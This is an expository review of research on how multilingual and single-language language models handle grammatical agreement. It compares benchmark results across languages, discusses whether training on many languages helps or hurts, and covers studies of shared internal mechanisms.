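In *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions about the grammar of 2,660 languages, such as whether adjectives come before nouns. They too found that the size of a language's Wikipedia and the availability of other texts predicted accuracy better than the language's family or location. But a model could learn facts about a language's grammar from descriptions in English without being able to use the language.

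Models trained on a single language can show whether low scores come from the language itself. The multilingual model XLM-R scored 87.6% on the Welsh part of MultiBLiMP. A Welsh model introduced in *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a paper on a large collection of web text, scored 99.6%, so the Welsh sentence pairs are not too hard for a language model. The two models also differ in design and training, so the comparison doesn't show whether XLM-R had too little Welsh text or was held back by having to learn many other languages.

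The best evidence that more training text improves agreement comes from experiments that change only the amount of text, such as the Romanian one with video captions. But the models in that experiment were small and trained only on Romanian, so the gain may be different in a large model that is also trained on related languages. Chen and Jumelet propose training models from scratch on different mixtures of languages. Researchers could then vary the amount of Romanian while keeping the amounts of Italian and Spanish the same.

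## Does training on many languages help or hurt?

Agreement works in much the same way in French, Spanish and Italian, so a model that has learned it in one of them might need less text to learn it in another. But every added language also brings thousands of words and endings, and a model has a limited number of parameters in which to store them. Adding languages may therefore leave less capacity for each one. Researchers call the loss in performance that can result the "curse of multilinguality".

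### One LSTM for five languages

Mueller and colleagues expected that what a model learned about grammar from one language would help it with others. They trained an LSTM on the combined Wikipedia text of the five CLAMS languages, five times as much text as each single-language LSTM had. In every language, it was less accurate on number agreement than the single-language LSTM.

| Language | Single-language LSTMs | Multilingual LSTM | Construction with the largest drop |
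|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 74% | Within an object relative clause (89% to 79%) |
| French | 83% | 78% | Long coordination (85% to 72%) |
| German | 90% | 81% | Long coordination (96% to 73%) |
| Hebrew | 88% | 81% | Long coordination (84% to 70%) |
| Russian | 85% | 76% | Simple agreement (91% to 75%) |

The multilingual model saw as much text in each language as the models trained on that language alone, so these drops must come from learning the languages together. However, Mueller and colleagues used settings that had worked well for a single language, including layers of 800 units, and they note that a larger network might have done better. The experiment therefore shows that five languages did worse in a network sized for one, as expected if languages compete for capacity, but it doesn't show that the drops would remain in a larger network.

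Mueller and colleagues also compared multilingual BERT with the English BERT on English sentences. The English model averaged 89% on subject-verb agreement and the multilingual one 87%. The gap comes entirely from two constructions that leave out *that*, as in *the farmer the parents love swims*, where the multilingual model scored 18 and 22 points lower. Without those two, the multilingual model would lead by about 93% to 90%. The two models also have different vocabularies, and each score covers only pairs whose verbs are in the model's vocabulary, so the comparison is weak evidence for competition between languages.

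### Adding French or Spanish to Italian

Sharing grammatical knowledge across five languages is hard, especially when they include Hebrew and Russian. Dhar and Bisazza (2020) tried an easier case in *Understanding Cross-Lingual Syntactic Transfer in Multilingual Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained LSTMs on 10 million tokens of Italian, either alone or together with 80 million tokens of French or Spanish. They tested number agreement on the Italian treebank sentences of Gulordava and colleagues and on the nonsense versions of those sentences.

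| Training text | Original sentences | Nonsense sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Italian only | 79.8% | 79.4% |
| Italian and French | 74.8% | 72.4% |
| Italian and French, no shared words | 85.7% | 77.6% |
| Italian and Spanish | 86.8% | 80.7% |

Adding French to the Italian training data lowered accuracy, while adding Spanish raised it. On the original sentences, adding Spanish helped as much as using eight times as much Italian, which gave 86.6%. There are only 119 original sentences, so the 5-point loss with French is a difference of about six sentences. The loss on the much larger set of nonsense sentences is better evidence that French interfered.

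Dhar and Bisazza found no convincing linguistic explanation for the difference between French and Spanish. Judging by their third row, shared embeddings may have contributed to it. In the ordinary setup, a word spelled the same way in both training languages had a single embedding. When they attached a language label to every word, so that no embedding was shared, adding French raised accuracy on the original sentences by 6 points instead of lowering it.

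Spelling may matter because the same written form can be singular in one language and plural in another. *Porte* means "door" in French but "doors" in Italian, where many feminine plurals end in *-e*. A model with one embedding for both would get contradictory evidence about whether *porte* is singular. Spanish causes fewer such conflicts, since *casa* ("house") is singular in both Spanish and Italian and Spanish plurals end in *-s*. Dhar and Bisazza didn't test this explanation, and it can't be complete, because the model with separate embeddings still scored slightly lower than the Italian-only model on nonsense sentences.

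Mueller and colleagues cite this study as finding no transfer between French and Italian. That is accurate for the nonsense sentences, which Dhar and Bisazza treat as the test of pure grammar. But these sentences may be poorly suited to detecting a benefit, since the published score for the model trained on eight times as much Italian is also 79.4%. That score may be unreliable, because a similar LSTM by Gulordava and colleagues reached 85.5%.

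### Small single-language models against Llama

Small models trained on one language can still beat newer models that are far larger than these LSTMs. On MultiBLiMP, which combines number, person and gender agreement, Jumelet and colleagues found that the monolingual Goldfish models did significantly better than the base version of Llama 3 8B in 39 of 70 languages and significantly worse in 7.

That paper gives two sizes for the Goldfish models, 500 million parameters in the text and 125 million in a table. The 125 million figure is correct. *Goldfish* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the models, puts the largest at 125 million, so Llama 3 8B is about 64 times as big.

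Jumelet and colleagues leave open whether Llama did worse because it had too little text in many languages or because one network had to handle them all. Several facts suggest that the cause was too little text. More than 90% of Llama 3's training text is English. Chang and colleagues searched for sources in each language and, in 106 languages, collected more text than FineWeb2, a large collection of web pages, contains. In some languages, a Goldfish model may therefore have been trained on more text than Llama. Llama also does not fall behind where text is plentiful. In English it scored 99.4% and Goldfish 96.4%, and in the 18 languages that the Aya developers targeted, both averaged 95.2%.

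These facts don't rule out competition between languages, which could also do the most harm to those with the least text. Tokenization is a third possibility. Each Goldfish model has a vocabulary of up to 50,000 tokens for its one language, while Llama's languages share a vocabulary, and models do worse when the correct form is split into more tokens.

Chang and colleagues ran their own MultiBLiMP comparison with smaller multilingual models in 74 languages. Goldfish averaged 78.8%, compared with 72.3% for Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters and 78.0% for Gemma 3 with 1 billion. A multilingual model thus needed about eight times as many parameters as Goldfish to come close to its score. Jumelet and colleagues report 93.8% for Goldfish on their 70 languages, so the two papers' averages are not comparable.

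### Keeping the amount of text constant

Researchers can separate the effect of competition between languages from the effect of a lack of text by keeping the text in one language the same and adding other languages. *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by the same group, did this with more than 8,400 small multilingual models. Each model had one target language, with a fixed tokenizer, and ten added languages.

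The study measured how well the models predicted text, rather than agreement, and expressed the effect of the added languages as an equivalent amount of target-language text. For each language, the researchers fitted a curve to the results of single-language models:

performance ≈ c − a × x⁻ᵇ

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of the number of training tokens, and a, b and c are the curve's parameters. Suppose a model is trained on 1 million tokens of Welsh plus other languages, and according to the curve, a Welsh-only model would need 1.33 million tokens to predict Welsh equally well. The other languages then helped as much as 33% more Welsh text would have.

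That was the average gain in the best case, when the target language had 1 million tokens and the added languages resembled it. Adding dissimilar languages helped as much as 22% more target text would have. When the target language had 1 billion tokens, adding a billion tokens of other languages hurt as much as losing 63% of the target text. The figure rose to 88% in the smallest models, which suggests that limited capacity caused the harm. Even the largest models had only about 45 million parameters, though, and *ATLAS* found that interference between languages shrinks as models grow.

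This pattern fits the earlier results. The CLAMS languages each had 80 million tokens, enough for an LSTM to learn a good deal from one language alone, so adding the others mostly took up capacity. Italian had only 10 million tokens in Dhar and Bisazza's experiment, so adding a related language could help more.

Languages don't always compete, even in small models. In *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM*, Zeng, Feng and Frank (2026) trained GPT-2 models on 50 million words of English dialogue and 50 million words of Spanish, Chinese or Dutch. On an English grammar test, the bilingual models did about as well as models trained on the English half alone. The result held for models with 39 million parameters instead of 124 million.

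But the dialogues were simple conversations with children, generated by a language model, and were very easy to predict. English-only models did almost as well with 50 million words as with 100 million, so a modest loss of capacity would probably not show either. Zeng and colleagues also tested the second language, Spanish, with MultiBLiMP. They found that sentence length in the Spanish test partly predicts which sentences are correct, which gave even English-only models some apparent success.

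A developer with a fixed budget faces a different choice, because adding French then means removing English. Binyamin and Sulem (2026), in *Learning from Child-Directed Speech in Two-Language Scenarios*, compared models trained on 2.5 million tokens of one language with models trained on half as much of each. These are their CLAMS scores, again for number agreement, for BabyBERTa, a small masked model:

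| Training text | Tested in English: one language | Tested in English: both | Tested in French: one language | Tested in French: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to children | 58.8% | 53.9% | 59.5% | 58.9% |
| Wikipedia | 50.3% | 63.1% | 51.0% | 60.1% |

With Wikipedia text, the bilingual BabyBERTa did better than the single-language models despite having half as much text in each language, but the single-language models were at chance. Padovani and colleagues' French GPT-2 reached 80% on CLAMS with a similar amount of Wikipedia text, so something in the training or scoring seems to have held BabyBERTa back, and the second language may have compensated for it. A RoBERTa model trained on the same Wikipedia text gained less than one point in either language from bilingual training.

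Some of the apparent competition between languages may come from poor data. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on selecting text for a 20-trillion-token multilingual collection, argues that the curse of multilinguality results from correctable faults in the training data. This claim is compatible with the results for very small models, because better text could reduce the loss in performance without removing the limit on capacity.

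### Using an English direction to change Italian agreement

Accuracy shows whether languages help or hurt each other, but not whether a model handles them in the same way. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, by Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, looks for agreement inside the model. For number, the method has four steps:

1. The model reads *The man near the cabinet*, which requires *is*, and *The men near the cabinet*, which requires *are*. At one layer and one position in the sentence, the researchers record the model's internal activity as a list of numbers, b for the first sentence and s for the second.
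2. They choose a direction a, which is a list of weights with length 1. They replace the part of b that lies along this direction with the corresponding part of s and leave everything else unchanged.
3. They adjust a over 100 training steps until this replacement makes the model predict *are* after *The man near the cabinet*.
4. They use the same direction on Italian sentences, *L'uomo vicino alla tavola* and *Gli uomini vicino alla tavola* ("the man/the men near the table"). If the model now switches from *è* ("is") to *sono* ("are"), a direction found only in English also controls number in Italian.

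The replacement in step 2 is

new b = b + (s·a − b·a) a

In an invented example with two-number vectors, let b = (3, 1), s = (−2, 4) and a = (1, 0). Then b·a is 3 and s·a is −2, so the new b is (−2, 1). Only the first number, which here represents singular or plural, has changed.

Boguraev and colleagues repeated this at each layer and at several positions in four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. Two, mGPT and TinyAya, were designed for many languages, and the other two were versions of Llama 3.2. The study covers 15 languages, with 12 in the number test, 13 in a gender test and 7 in a test of embedded questions such as *I know what she saw*.

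This kind of search could find a direction that changes the output for an unrelated reason, so the study includes controls. A direction for number should not shift the model between arbitrary words such as *dog* and *give* or affect embedded questions, but it should work for verbs not used in the search, such as *has* and *have*. In all four models, directions transferred significantly better to other languages than to the unrelated words or constructions. The number directions also worked with the new verbs, so they were not specific to *is* and *are*.

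Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax, as measured by a database of grammatical features. This held at every sentence position and for all three constructions. The cause could still be something other than syntax, because languages with similar syntax also tend to share more tokens and related words. Shared tokens can't be the whole explanation, since directions also transferred between languages with different scripts.

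The amount of training text seemed to matter less than a language's similarity to the others, but the researchers could check this only for mGPT. They scored each language by how well directions transferred to and from it. In the number test, this score had a correlation of 0.23 with the amount of text and 0.59 with the language's average similarity to the others. In the gender test, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.85. With only 13 languages, that difference is too small to dismiss the amount of text.

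The gender test matches pronouns to men's and women's names, as in *James lied because he* and *Mary lied because she*, so it doesn't involve grammatical gender. It includes Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which have none. It shows only that the models share a way of tracking whether a person is male or female.

### Shared features in Llama and Aya

Brinkmann and colleagues measured how much a model uses the same features for grammar in different languages. They obtained the features with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into many features, only a few of them active at a time. One feature was influential for gender in 15 languages. Of the 32 most influential features for a grammatical property, up to half were the same across languages. Number, which more of the languages have, showed more overlap than gender.

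Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B had similar amounts of overlap, even though Llama's training text is overwhelmingly English and Aya's developers designed it for 23 languages. A balanced mixture of languages therefore doesn't seem necessary for shared features to develop.

The researchers also changed single features while a model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and rarely affected the other two. For some properties, changing one feature was not enough. The researchers also often had to push features far beyond their normal values, which sometimes produced nonsense.

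Sparse autoencoders have a further weakness. In studies cited by Boguraev and colleagues, the autoencoders found seemingly meaningful features even in untrained models, and found different features each time they were retrained. The evidence of sharing is more convincing for grammatical number, where two methods with different weaknesses agree, than for noun gender, where it comes mainly from Brinkmann and colleagues' classifiers.

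### Why shared mechanisms don't guarantee high accuracy

To choose *verte* in *la table est verte*, a model must learn that *table* is feminine and that *verte* is the feminine form, in addition to the agreement rule that French shares with other languages. It must learn such facts about words separately for each language.

Suppose that a multilingual model applies the agreement rule correctly 98% of the time but knows the gender of only 88% of the test nouns. A French-only model applies the rule 95% of the time and knows 98% of the nouns. If both guess whenever either part fails, accuracy is

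accuracy = k × r + ½ (1 − k × r)

where k is the share of nouns known and r is how often the rule works. The multilingual model scores about 93% and the French-only model about 97%. In this invented case, the multilingual model is better at agreement itself, perhaps thanks to its other languages, but it still gets the lower score.

Sharing can also cause errors directly, as it would if French *porte* ("door") made a model treat Italian *porte* ("doors") as singular. The studies of models' internal workings mostly used sentences the models already handled well. In Boguraev and colleagues' behavioural tests, accuracy was at least 90% in 115 of 128 combinations of model, language and construction. Their results show how models arrive at correct answers, while the losses in the LSTMs come from sentences those models got wrong.

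Training on related languages could both help and hurt a model's handling of noun gender. "Moon" is feminine in French (*lune*) and Italian (*luna*), but "sea" is feminine in French (*mer*) and masculine in Italian (*mare*). None of the training experiments shows which effect is stronger, because they tested number agreement, combined several features or measured only how well models predict text. Researchers could find out by adding Italian to a fixed amount of French and separately testing French nouns whose gender matches the Italian and those whose gender differs.

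## What do high scores on subject-verb agreement leave untested?

The MultiBLiMP benchmark tests whether verbs and participles agree with their subjects, so a model can do well on the French part without having to choose between *le* and *la*. French also marks gender on articles, on adjectives inside the noun phrase and on pronouns. Some participles agree with an object, as in *la lettre que j'ai écrite* ("the letter that I wrote"), where *écrite* matches *lettre*.

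### Why multilingual tests centre on subjects and verbs

Universal Dependencies (UD) treebanks label the subject of each verb, so examples of subject-verb agreement are easy to extract. Examples of articles and adjectives agreeing with nouns would be almost as easy to extract, since UD also links these words to their nouns. Bacon and Regier's test of BERT included both.

Other phenomena take more work to test. UD's basic annotation doesn't record which noun a pronoun like *elle* refers to. Participle agreement with objects needs a separate rule for each language. In French, for example, a participle after *avoir* agrees with its direct object only if the object comes first. Some phenomena are also too rare for a fully automatic method, which is the reason *BLiMPPI* gives for setting up its test of polarity items one language at a time.

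### Four places where Russian shows gender

Taktasheva and colleagues wrote rules for 45 types of Russian sentence pair, with 1,000 pairs of each type. They grouped these types into 12 phenomena, from word endings to tense. Seven of the types test gender alone, so the benchmark can show whether a model that handles gender on verbs also handles it elsewhere. The table gives accuracy for five of the 25 models.

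| Word that must show the gender | ruGPT-3.5 13B | mGPT 13B | XGLM 7.5B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb or other predicate: *postroen Kongress-tsentr* ("a congress centre has been built") | 90.9% | 83.8% | 78.8% | 90.0% | 88.2% |
| Adjective or determiner: *togo sezona* ("of that season") | 97.4% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 87.8% | 84.2% |
| Relative pronoun: *tekhnika, kotoruyu on izobrel* ("the technique that he invented") | 98.8% | 96.3% | 96.2% | 61.4% | 33.5% |
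| Words like *sam* ("itself"): *samo povestvovanie* ("the narrative itself") | 97.7% | 83.0% | 94.0% | 90.3% | 62.0% |

Native speakers scored 98% on all four. Llama 2 scored 9 points higher than XGLM on predicates but 63 points lower on relative pronouns. A test limited to subjects and verbs would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order for relative pronouns.

Llama 2 scored 33.5%, which is also far below chance, so it preferred the wrong pronoun in about two-thirds of the pairs. In the published example the wrong form is *kotoryj*, the masculine form found in dictionaries, and a preference for this form could lower the score. The tokenizer is another possible cause, because the researchers compared average probabilities per token. But the tokenizer can't explain every such failure, because a compressed version of multilingual BERT scored 30.0% on these pairs, while the original,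 which uses the same tokenizer, scored 90.4%.

In the Russian results, whether gender was harder than number for ruGPT-3.5, the best model overall, depended on the type of agreement. Its accuracy on predicates was 5.1 points lower for gender (90.9% against 96.0%), but on relative pronouns it was 3.5 points higher. On adjectives and words like *sam*, the difference was about one point or less. The two features were tested on different sentences, and the gender pairs for predicates may be harder because they exclude many sentences in which a person's sex would have revealed the answer. Taktasheva and colleagues did not change a predicate's gender when the subject was a name or a word for an occupation, because both genders can be correct there.

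Two other types of pair involve gender but don't test whether the model has learned the gender of a noun. In *Detey u Magnusa i Elizavety ne bylo* ("Magnus and Elizaveta had no children"), the subject is in the genitive case, so the verb has to be neuter singular whatever the noun. The verb takes the same form when the subject is a clause. mGPT 13B scored 98.2% on gender with genitive subjects but 83.8% with ordinary ones, so an average over all the subject-predicate pairs would overstate its accuracy on noun gender.

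Across all 45 types, ruGPT-3.5 averaged 95.9% and people 99.2%. In the hardest type for most models, the wrong sentence has an indefinite pronoun where a negative one is needed, such as a word for "ever" instead of *nikogda* in *On nikogda ne hodit v teatr* ("He never goes to the theatre"). ruGPT-3.5 scored 62.6% on this type and mGPT 13B only 5.4%. Taktasheva and colleagues conclude that models struggle with when these pronouns are allowed. But mGPT scored 99.7% on the reverse type, where the indefinite pronoun is correct and the negative one is wrong. A model that always preferred the indefinite pronoun would score 0% on the first type and 100% on the second, so mGPT's two scores may reflect a nearly constant preference. Faulty pairs may also have lowered scores on the first type, since the students who checked the benchmark accepted only 80% of its pairs.

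### Subjects and objects in Urdu

In Urdu, the verb sometimes agrees with the object, so a test can check gender on verbs without involving the subject. Adeeba and colleagues divide their ten phenomena into 19 types of pair. In one type, *ek kisan ne char ekar gandum boi* ("a farmer sowed four acres of wheat"), the verb must be feminine to match *gandum* ("wheat"). In another, the object has the marker *ko*, which requires a masculine singular verb.

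| What the pairs test | Pairs | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb and subject, gender | 267 | 67.0% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 93.3% |
| Verb and subject, number | 206 | 77.2% | 85.4% | 97.1% | 96.2% |
| Verb and subject, person | 305 | 85.6% | 92.8% | 95.1% | 97.7% |
| Verb and object, gender | 200 | 79.0% | 91.0% | 94.0% | 96.5% |
| Adjective and noun | 200 | 89.5% | 94.0% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
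| Masculine verb after an object with *ko* | 451 | 97.3% | 98.5% | 92.0% | 97.9% |

Llama 3 70B has the highest average score on the benchmark, 2.3 points above the base version of Gemma 3 27B, but it scores 9 points lower than Gemma on gender agreement with the subject. The ten models that Adeeba and colleagues list as pretrained also did worst on this type out of the 19, averaging 80.9%. People found it relatively hard too, so some of the pairs may be unclear.

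The last row of the table suggests that Llama 3 8B may have a general preference for masculine verbs. The correct verb in that row is always masculine, so a model with this preference would do very well. Llama scored 97.3% on these pairs but 67.0% on gender agreement with the subject, whereas Gemma's two scores are almost the same. Separate scores for masculine and feminine subjects could confirm the preference, but the published results don't include them.

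More training on Urdu seems to help. Alif, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with additional Urdu pretraining and post-training, scored 80.9% on gender agreement with the subject, 14 percentage points above Llama 3 8B. The added training may not explain the whole gap, because Alif is built on Llama 3.1 rather than Llama 3.

Adeeba and colleagues also conclude that gender agreement gets harder as the subject and verb move apart. Their example is a sentence about a female teacher who, after the lesson, would sit comfortably on a chair and sleep. Most models, including Llama 3 70B, preferred the version with a masculine verb. But the paper doesn't report accuracy by distance, and in the larger MultiBLiMP analysis, distance alone did not weaken models' preference for the correct sentence.

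### French participles and prepositions

The Quebec French benchmark covers 20 phenomena, including participle agreement, which it tests with 97 pairs. Beauchemin and colleagues tested 77 open models, and even good ones made some errors on participles. Qwen2.5 7B matched the official guide on 92 of the 97 pairs, while the majority choice of the twelve student judges matched it on 88. On adjective agreement, the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B scored 95% and the students 94%. Neither set has a separate score for gender.

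The models did much worse on prepositions left without a following noun. Qwen2.5 72B, the best model in the paper's main table, chose the recommended sentence in 38 of 63 pairs, while the students chose it in 53. Many smaller models scored well below 50%, so they usually preferred the sentence the guide rejects. The models were also weak on word meaning, where the base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 75.2% and the students scored 81.4%.

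A broader test isn't always harder, though. Nearly all the models scored higher on the Quebec benchmark than on the 255 French pairs from MultiBLiMP that Beauchemin and colleagues used for comparison. They also write that post-training lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score on standard negation by 11 points, but this should be about 5, since their results table shows a drop from 94.7% to 89.5%.

*SyntaxGym for French* (Bladier, Deulofeu and Nasr, 2026), a second French resource, follows the tradition of the English and Spanish SyntaxGym. It presents a set of manually validated minimal pairs, uses them to test French and multilingual models, and looks for transfer effects between languages.

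### Polarity items in 33 languages

*BLiMPPI* tests another part of grammar in 33 languages, so researchers can compare its results with those for agreement. Its 12,866 sentence pairs cover words like *ever* and *anymore*, along with words like Spanish *ningún* ("no" or "any"), which normally needs another negative when it follows the verb. One Spanish pair contrasts *No vi ningún resultado* ("I didn't see any result") with *Vi ningún resultado*, which is ungrammatical because *no* is missing.

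Twenty-eight of the languages are also in MultiBLiMP, which allows a comparison of six models on both tests.

| Model | Polarity items | Agreement (MultiBLiMP) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.8% | 97.6% |
| Goldfish (single-language models) | 95.1% | 96.4% |
| Llama 70B | 94.9% | 96.5% |
| Llama 8B | 89.4% | 94.2% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 83.6% | 92.8% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 77.8% | 89.1% |

The six models' average score is lower on polarity items than on subject-verb agreement in 23 of the 28 languages. In Greek the averages are 87.5% and 98.6%, and in Slovak they are 80.7% and 90.3%. Russian is an exception, at 98.3% on polarity items and 96.9% on agreement. The gap is widest for the models that are weakest on agreement. *BLiMPPI* suggests that models need more text in a language to learn polarity items, because these are much rarer than verbs with subjects.

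Sentence length may also affect scores. Removing a negative makes the wrong sentence shorter, which can raise its probability. Seven languages have both pairs of this kind and pairs in which one word replaces another. The twelve multilingual models in the main evaluation averaged 90.8% on the removal pairs and 93.1% on the replacement pairs, so any effect of length there is small. It could be larger for a model that performs poorly in the language.

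Icelandic has the largest gap, 66.7% for polarity items against 86.4% for agreement, but much of it comes from a single model. EuroLLM, which was not pretrained on Icelandic, got only 3 of the 47 polarity pairs right. Without it, the gap shrinks from about 20 points to 11. Russian has 4,199 polarity pairs, but Serbian has only 24, Hungarian 13 and Indonesian 6, so one error in Indonesian lowers a model's score by 17 points.

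The study also checked how many pairs a model could solve from short word sequences alone. For each language, the researchers trained a 5-gram model, which predicts a word from the four words before it. These models averaged 63.2%. The multilingual models scored 94.5% on the pairs that the 5-gram models got right and 87.7% on the rest. The same check would be useful for articles and adjectives because they usually stand next to their nouns, so a model could choose *la* before *table* just by having seen the two words together.

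### Sentences written to fool models

All of these tests compare two versions of a sentence. Burkert and colleagues instead showed models one sentence at a time and asked whether it had any grammar or spelling issues. The grammar part of M-GATE has 100 sentences per language, half of them correct. Three professional linguists per language wrote the sentences and checked each other's work. In the languages other than English, the errors involve rules that English lacks. One Czech sentence uses the dative after *vyvarovat se* ("to avoid"), which requires the genitive.

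The researchers score the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of wrong sentences the model flags, and FN is the number it misses. TN is the number of correct sentences it accepts, and FP is the number it flags by mistake. An MCC of 1 means every answer is right, and 0 means the model does no better than chance.

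The best of more than 50 recent models reached only 0.36. Suppose that a model flags 26 of the 50 wrong sentences and 9 of the 50 correct ones. Its MCC is

(26 × 41 − 9 × 24) / √(35 × 50 × 50 × 65) ≈ 0.36

and its accuracy is 67%. The invented numbers also match the kind of error that Burkert and colleagues found most often, which was accepting a wrong sentence. Most models were close to chance, including some that translated well. Letting models reason before answering had a smaller effect here than on translation, and made some of them worse.

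The researchers selected the test sentences for difficulty, so these scores don't measure the share of grammatical errors that models miss in ordinary text. They kept only the hardest of the sentences that at least two of five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, got wrong. The choice of those five lowered the scores of related models, and Meta's models scored 0.11 higher on sentences selected without the Meta model's answers. The effect on the leading families was small, as the same check changed Google's scores by 0.02 and OpenAI's by −0.01. But sentences that several models get wrong are likely to be hard for others too.

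The question format may also lower the scores, as it did for many models in the comparisons of prompts and probabilities. M-GATE therefore doesn't contradict the near-perfect agreement scores in languages with a lot of web text, but it does show that users can't rely on these models to catch difficult errors. In the Ukrainian minimal pairs, models also did much worse on verbs' case requirements than on subject-verb agreement, so prompting and the selection of hard sentences probably aren't the only reasons models struggle.

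### One language in depth or many at once

Multilingual tests apply one procedure to many languages, so they are better for studying how the amount of training text affects agreement, while single-language tests are better for finding out how a model handles gender in a particular language. The Russian and Urdu benchmarks both found large weaknesses in gender that a model's overall score would have hidden, but their results are hard to compare because they cover different models and constructions. The results also date quickly. For example, the Russian study tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters, so newer models may no longer make the same errors on relative pronouns.

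The cost of depth is expert time. Taktasheva and colleagues needed three native-speaking computational linguists to write the rules for Russian alone.

*BLiMPPI* is a compromise between the two approaches. A shared program finds and changes the sentences, and a separate file for each language lists the relevant words and rules. Even so, BLiMPPI covered only a third as many languages as MultiBLiMP. It left out French, where the rules of negation are changing as *pas* alone replaces *ne … pas* in speech.

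A gender test could use the same design. The German file would list articles and adjectives, the French file would add participles, and the Urdu file would specify when the verb agrees with its object. Each target would need enough pairs for a separate score, as in the Russian benchmark.
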